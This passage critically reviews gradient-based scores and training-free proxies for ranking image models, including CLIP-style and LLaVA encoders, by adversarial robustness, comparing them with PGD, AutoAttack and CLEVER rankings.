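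Linearised robustness ranked the models nearly as well as CLEVER with far less computation. Scoring the 14 L-infinity classifiers took 27 seconds with linearised robustness and about four minutes with CLEVER, even though CLEVER used only 500 sampled points per picture instead of the original 512,000. The new score took 18 seconds. Linearised robustness and CLEVER did equally well on the L2 pool. CLEVER did better on the L-infinity classifiers, where it used the matching dual norm while linearised robustness apparently still used the L2 norm, but it did slightly worse on the CLIP-style models. The study did not test the plain gradient norm.

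FGSM's average agreement of 0.48 looks worse than guessing, in large part because every tie in a score counts as a disagreement. With ten pictures, accuracy can take only 11 values, so ties are unavoidable among 14 models. If a third of the pairs were tied and FGSM ordered 72% of the others correctly, its agreement would be 0.48. Ten pictures are too few to rank models by accuracy under attack, so this result isn't evidence that FGSM misleads when there are enough pictures.

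The L2 pool is easier to rank than its size suggests. Twelve of its 13 models are ResNets that one group trained with four budgets, and the last is a standard ResNet-50. PGD ranks every model trained with a larger budget above every model trained with a smaller one. A score that reflected only the training budget and ordered models with the same budget at random would therefore reach 0.92. The new score beats this, at 0.96, but CLEVER and linearised robustness do not.

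For the L-infinity classifiers, the paper also lists clean accuracy and published AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, so we can test clean accuracy as a simple baseline. It puts 72 of the 91 pairs of classifiers in the same order as AutoAttack, an agreement of 0.79. The new score reached 0.90 with faces and 0.89 with places. With settings chosen in advance on other models, it reached only 0.77 and 0.78.

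Nearly half of the pairs that clean accuracy orders incorrectly include the standard ResNet-50, which has high clean accuracy but no robustness. Among the 13 adversarially trained models, clean accuracy orders 87% of the pairs correctly. The gradient score does hardly better on these pairs, at about 88%, assuming it always ranked the standard network last. Its practical advantage is that it needs ten arbitrary images instead of a labelled test set.

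To test whether the positions of the gradient's edges matter, the shuffling experiment moves each pixel's gradient values to a random place without changing them. Average agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.62, so positions do matter. But on the L-infinity classifiers it fell only from 0.87 to 0.78, which is still above linearised robustness. Much of the information there must come from something that shuffling doesn't change, such as how often the three colour channels have the same sign, or how many entries pass the threshold. With a fixed threshold, the score would again depend on the size of the gradient.

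A high score may also overstate a model's robustness, since a network trained directly to have edge-aligned gradients was less robust than an adversarially trained one.

### Models that combine pictures and text

Agreement was lower on the CLIP-style models, mainly because of TeCoA4, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP. It ranks first of seven under PGD, with an accuracy of 30.4%, but usually fifth by the new score. Moving it to fifth place in the reference ranking would raise agreement from 0.80 to 0.97 with faces and from 0.77 to 0.96 with places.

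*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* suggests that attacks and gradient structure may capture different aspects of robustness. A simpler possibility is that one of the two rankings is wrong. PGD accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the reference attack used a single start, so AutoAttack might lower TeCoA4's result more than the others'. Nobody seems to have run AutoAttack on this pool of models, and until someone does, the disagreement counts against the gradient score.

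Architecture may also contribute. Five of the seven CLIP-style models and all five LLaVA encoders are vision transformers, and their gradients often break up along the borders of the image patches. Agreement with the known order was almost perfect within groups of ResNets, ConvNeXts or Swin transformers, but between 0.78 and 0.94 for plain vision transformers, even with settings chosen to match that order. However, most of these groups contained only two or three models.

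On the LLaVA versions, CLEVER and linearised robustness did little better than guessing, or did worse. But neither method is really defined for a chat model, because an open-ended answer has no fixed list of competing classes and so no margin. The study replaced the margin with ten minus the loss of the model's own answer, which may explain the failure. The new score needs only a loss, so it applies to chat models without changes. Its agreement of 0.73 is based on five models, or ten pairs.

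If the evaluator already knows the PGD ranking and picks the best of the 4,608 settings for each batch, average agreement rises to 0.98. The paper presents this oracle as evidence that better ways of choosing settings could bring large gains. Part of this increase comes from searching so many settings. Five models have only 120 possible orders, so 4,608 random orderings would almost certainly include the right one. For 14 models, the best of 4,608 random orderings would reach an agreement of about 0.86, while the oracle reached 0.96. The settings therefore contain real information about the larger pools, but 0.98 is not a realistic target.

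Knowing the correct order of all the models but one helped little. Agreement was 0.85 when the evaluator placed the remaining model.

### What a rank leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how accurate the models are or how much they differ. In the L-infinity pool, the fourth and fifth models have accuracies of 54.7% and 54.5% under AutoAttack, while the last two have 29.2% and 0%. Putting either pair in the wrong order lowers pairwise agreement by the same amount. Even a perfect ranking of ten models would not show whether any of them is robust enough to use.

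The ranking also depends on the attack, the budget and the task. A WideResNet-50-2 is tenth of the 14 models under PGD at 8/255 and twelfth under AutoAttack at 4/255. Of two versions of CLIP, TeCoA4 beats LEAF-CLIP by 27 points at classifying ImageNet pictures, but LEAF-CLIP is two points ahead at answering questions about pictures when the same encoders are used inside LLaVA. A single gradient score for each encoder could not match both results.

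*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* compares models only within a pool that shares the same task, norm, budget and attack, and proposes using the score to decide which models to attack first. In the main version of the score, the settings depend on which models are in the pool, so adding a model can change the other models' scores and even their order.

### Choosing an architecture before training

Some gradient scores rank networks that nobody has trained yet. They are meant for architecture search, in which a program compares many possible network designs and adversarially training each one would take far too long. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, score a design from its random initial weights with

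R = −exp(kt) × ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖₂/h.

A higher R should mean a more robust network after adversarial training. In the first factor, k is the average inner product between the gradients for different images with respect to the network's weights, and t is a constant. The second factor measures how much the input gradient changes over a step of length h in the FGSM direction v, so it resembles the curvature measures used to study the collapse of FGSM training.

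Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random designs in about 25 minutes on one graphics processor, then adversarially trained the one with the highest score. It kept 49.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 43.2% for a ResNet-18 and 48.6% for the best design from earlier search methods. The earlier methods that involved training took at least 20 times as long. In *TRNAS*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since proposed another training-free score for the same purpose.

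Finding one good design is easier than ranking all of them. Across 223 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between R and adversarial accuracy was 0.33, meaning that the two ordered about 67% of pairs the same way. The best of the earlier proxies for clean accuracy reached 0.23. Another of those proxies, built from the same average k as R, had a correlation of −0.29, so reversing its order would do nearly as well as R. The change in the input gradient therefore seems to add little to R's ability to rank networks.

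The theory behind R is also loose. It replaces a quantity computed on attacked images with the opposite of one computed on clean images, because the two tended to move in opposite directions. The error term in the proof is large enough to permit almost any relation between them. The step length h is 50, at least seven times the length of an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even if the pixel values are normalised. R therefore describes the gradient far outside the attacks' perturbation budget.

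On 6,466 networks with ordinary training, R's correlation with accuracy was 0.38 under all four attacks tested at a budget of 0.1/255. At larger budgets, the correlation rose to 0.47 for FGSM but disappeared for AutoAttack's version of PGD and for Square Attack. Feng and colleagues explain that these networks have almost no accuracy left to rank under strong attacks.

Designs without skip connections also tend to score well on R, and they made up most of the top 100. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that networks without them often train badly and end up less robust. A score based on the initial weights cannot detect this problem.
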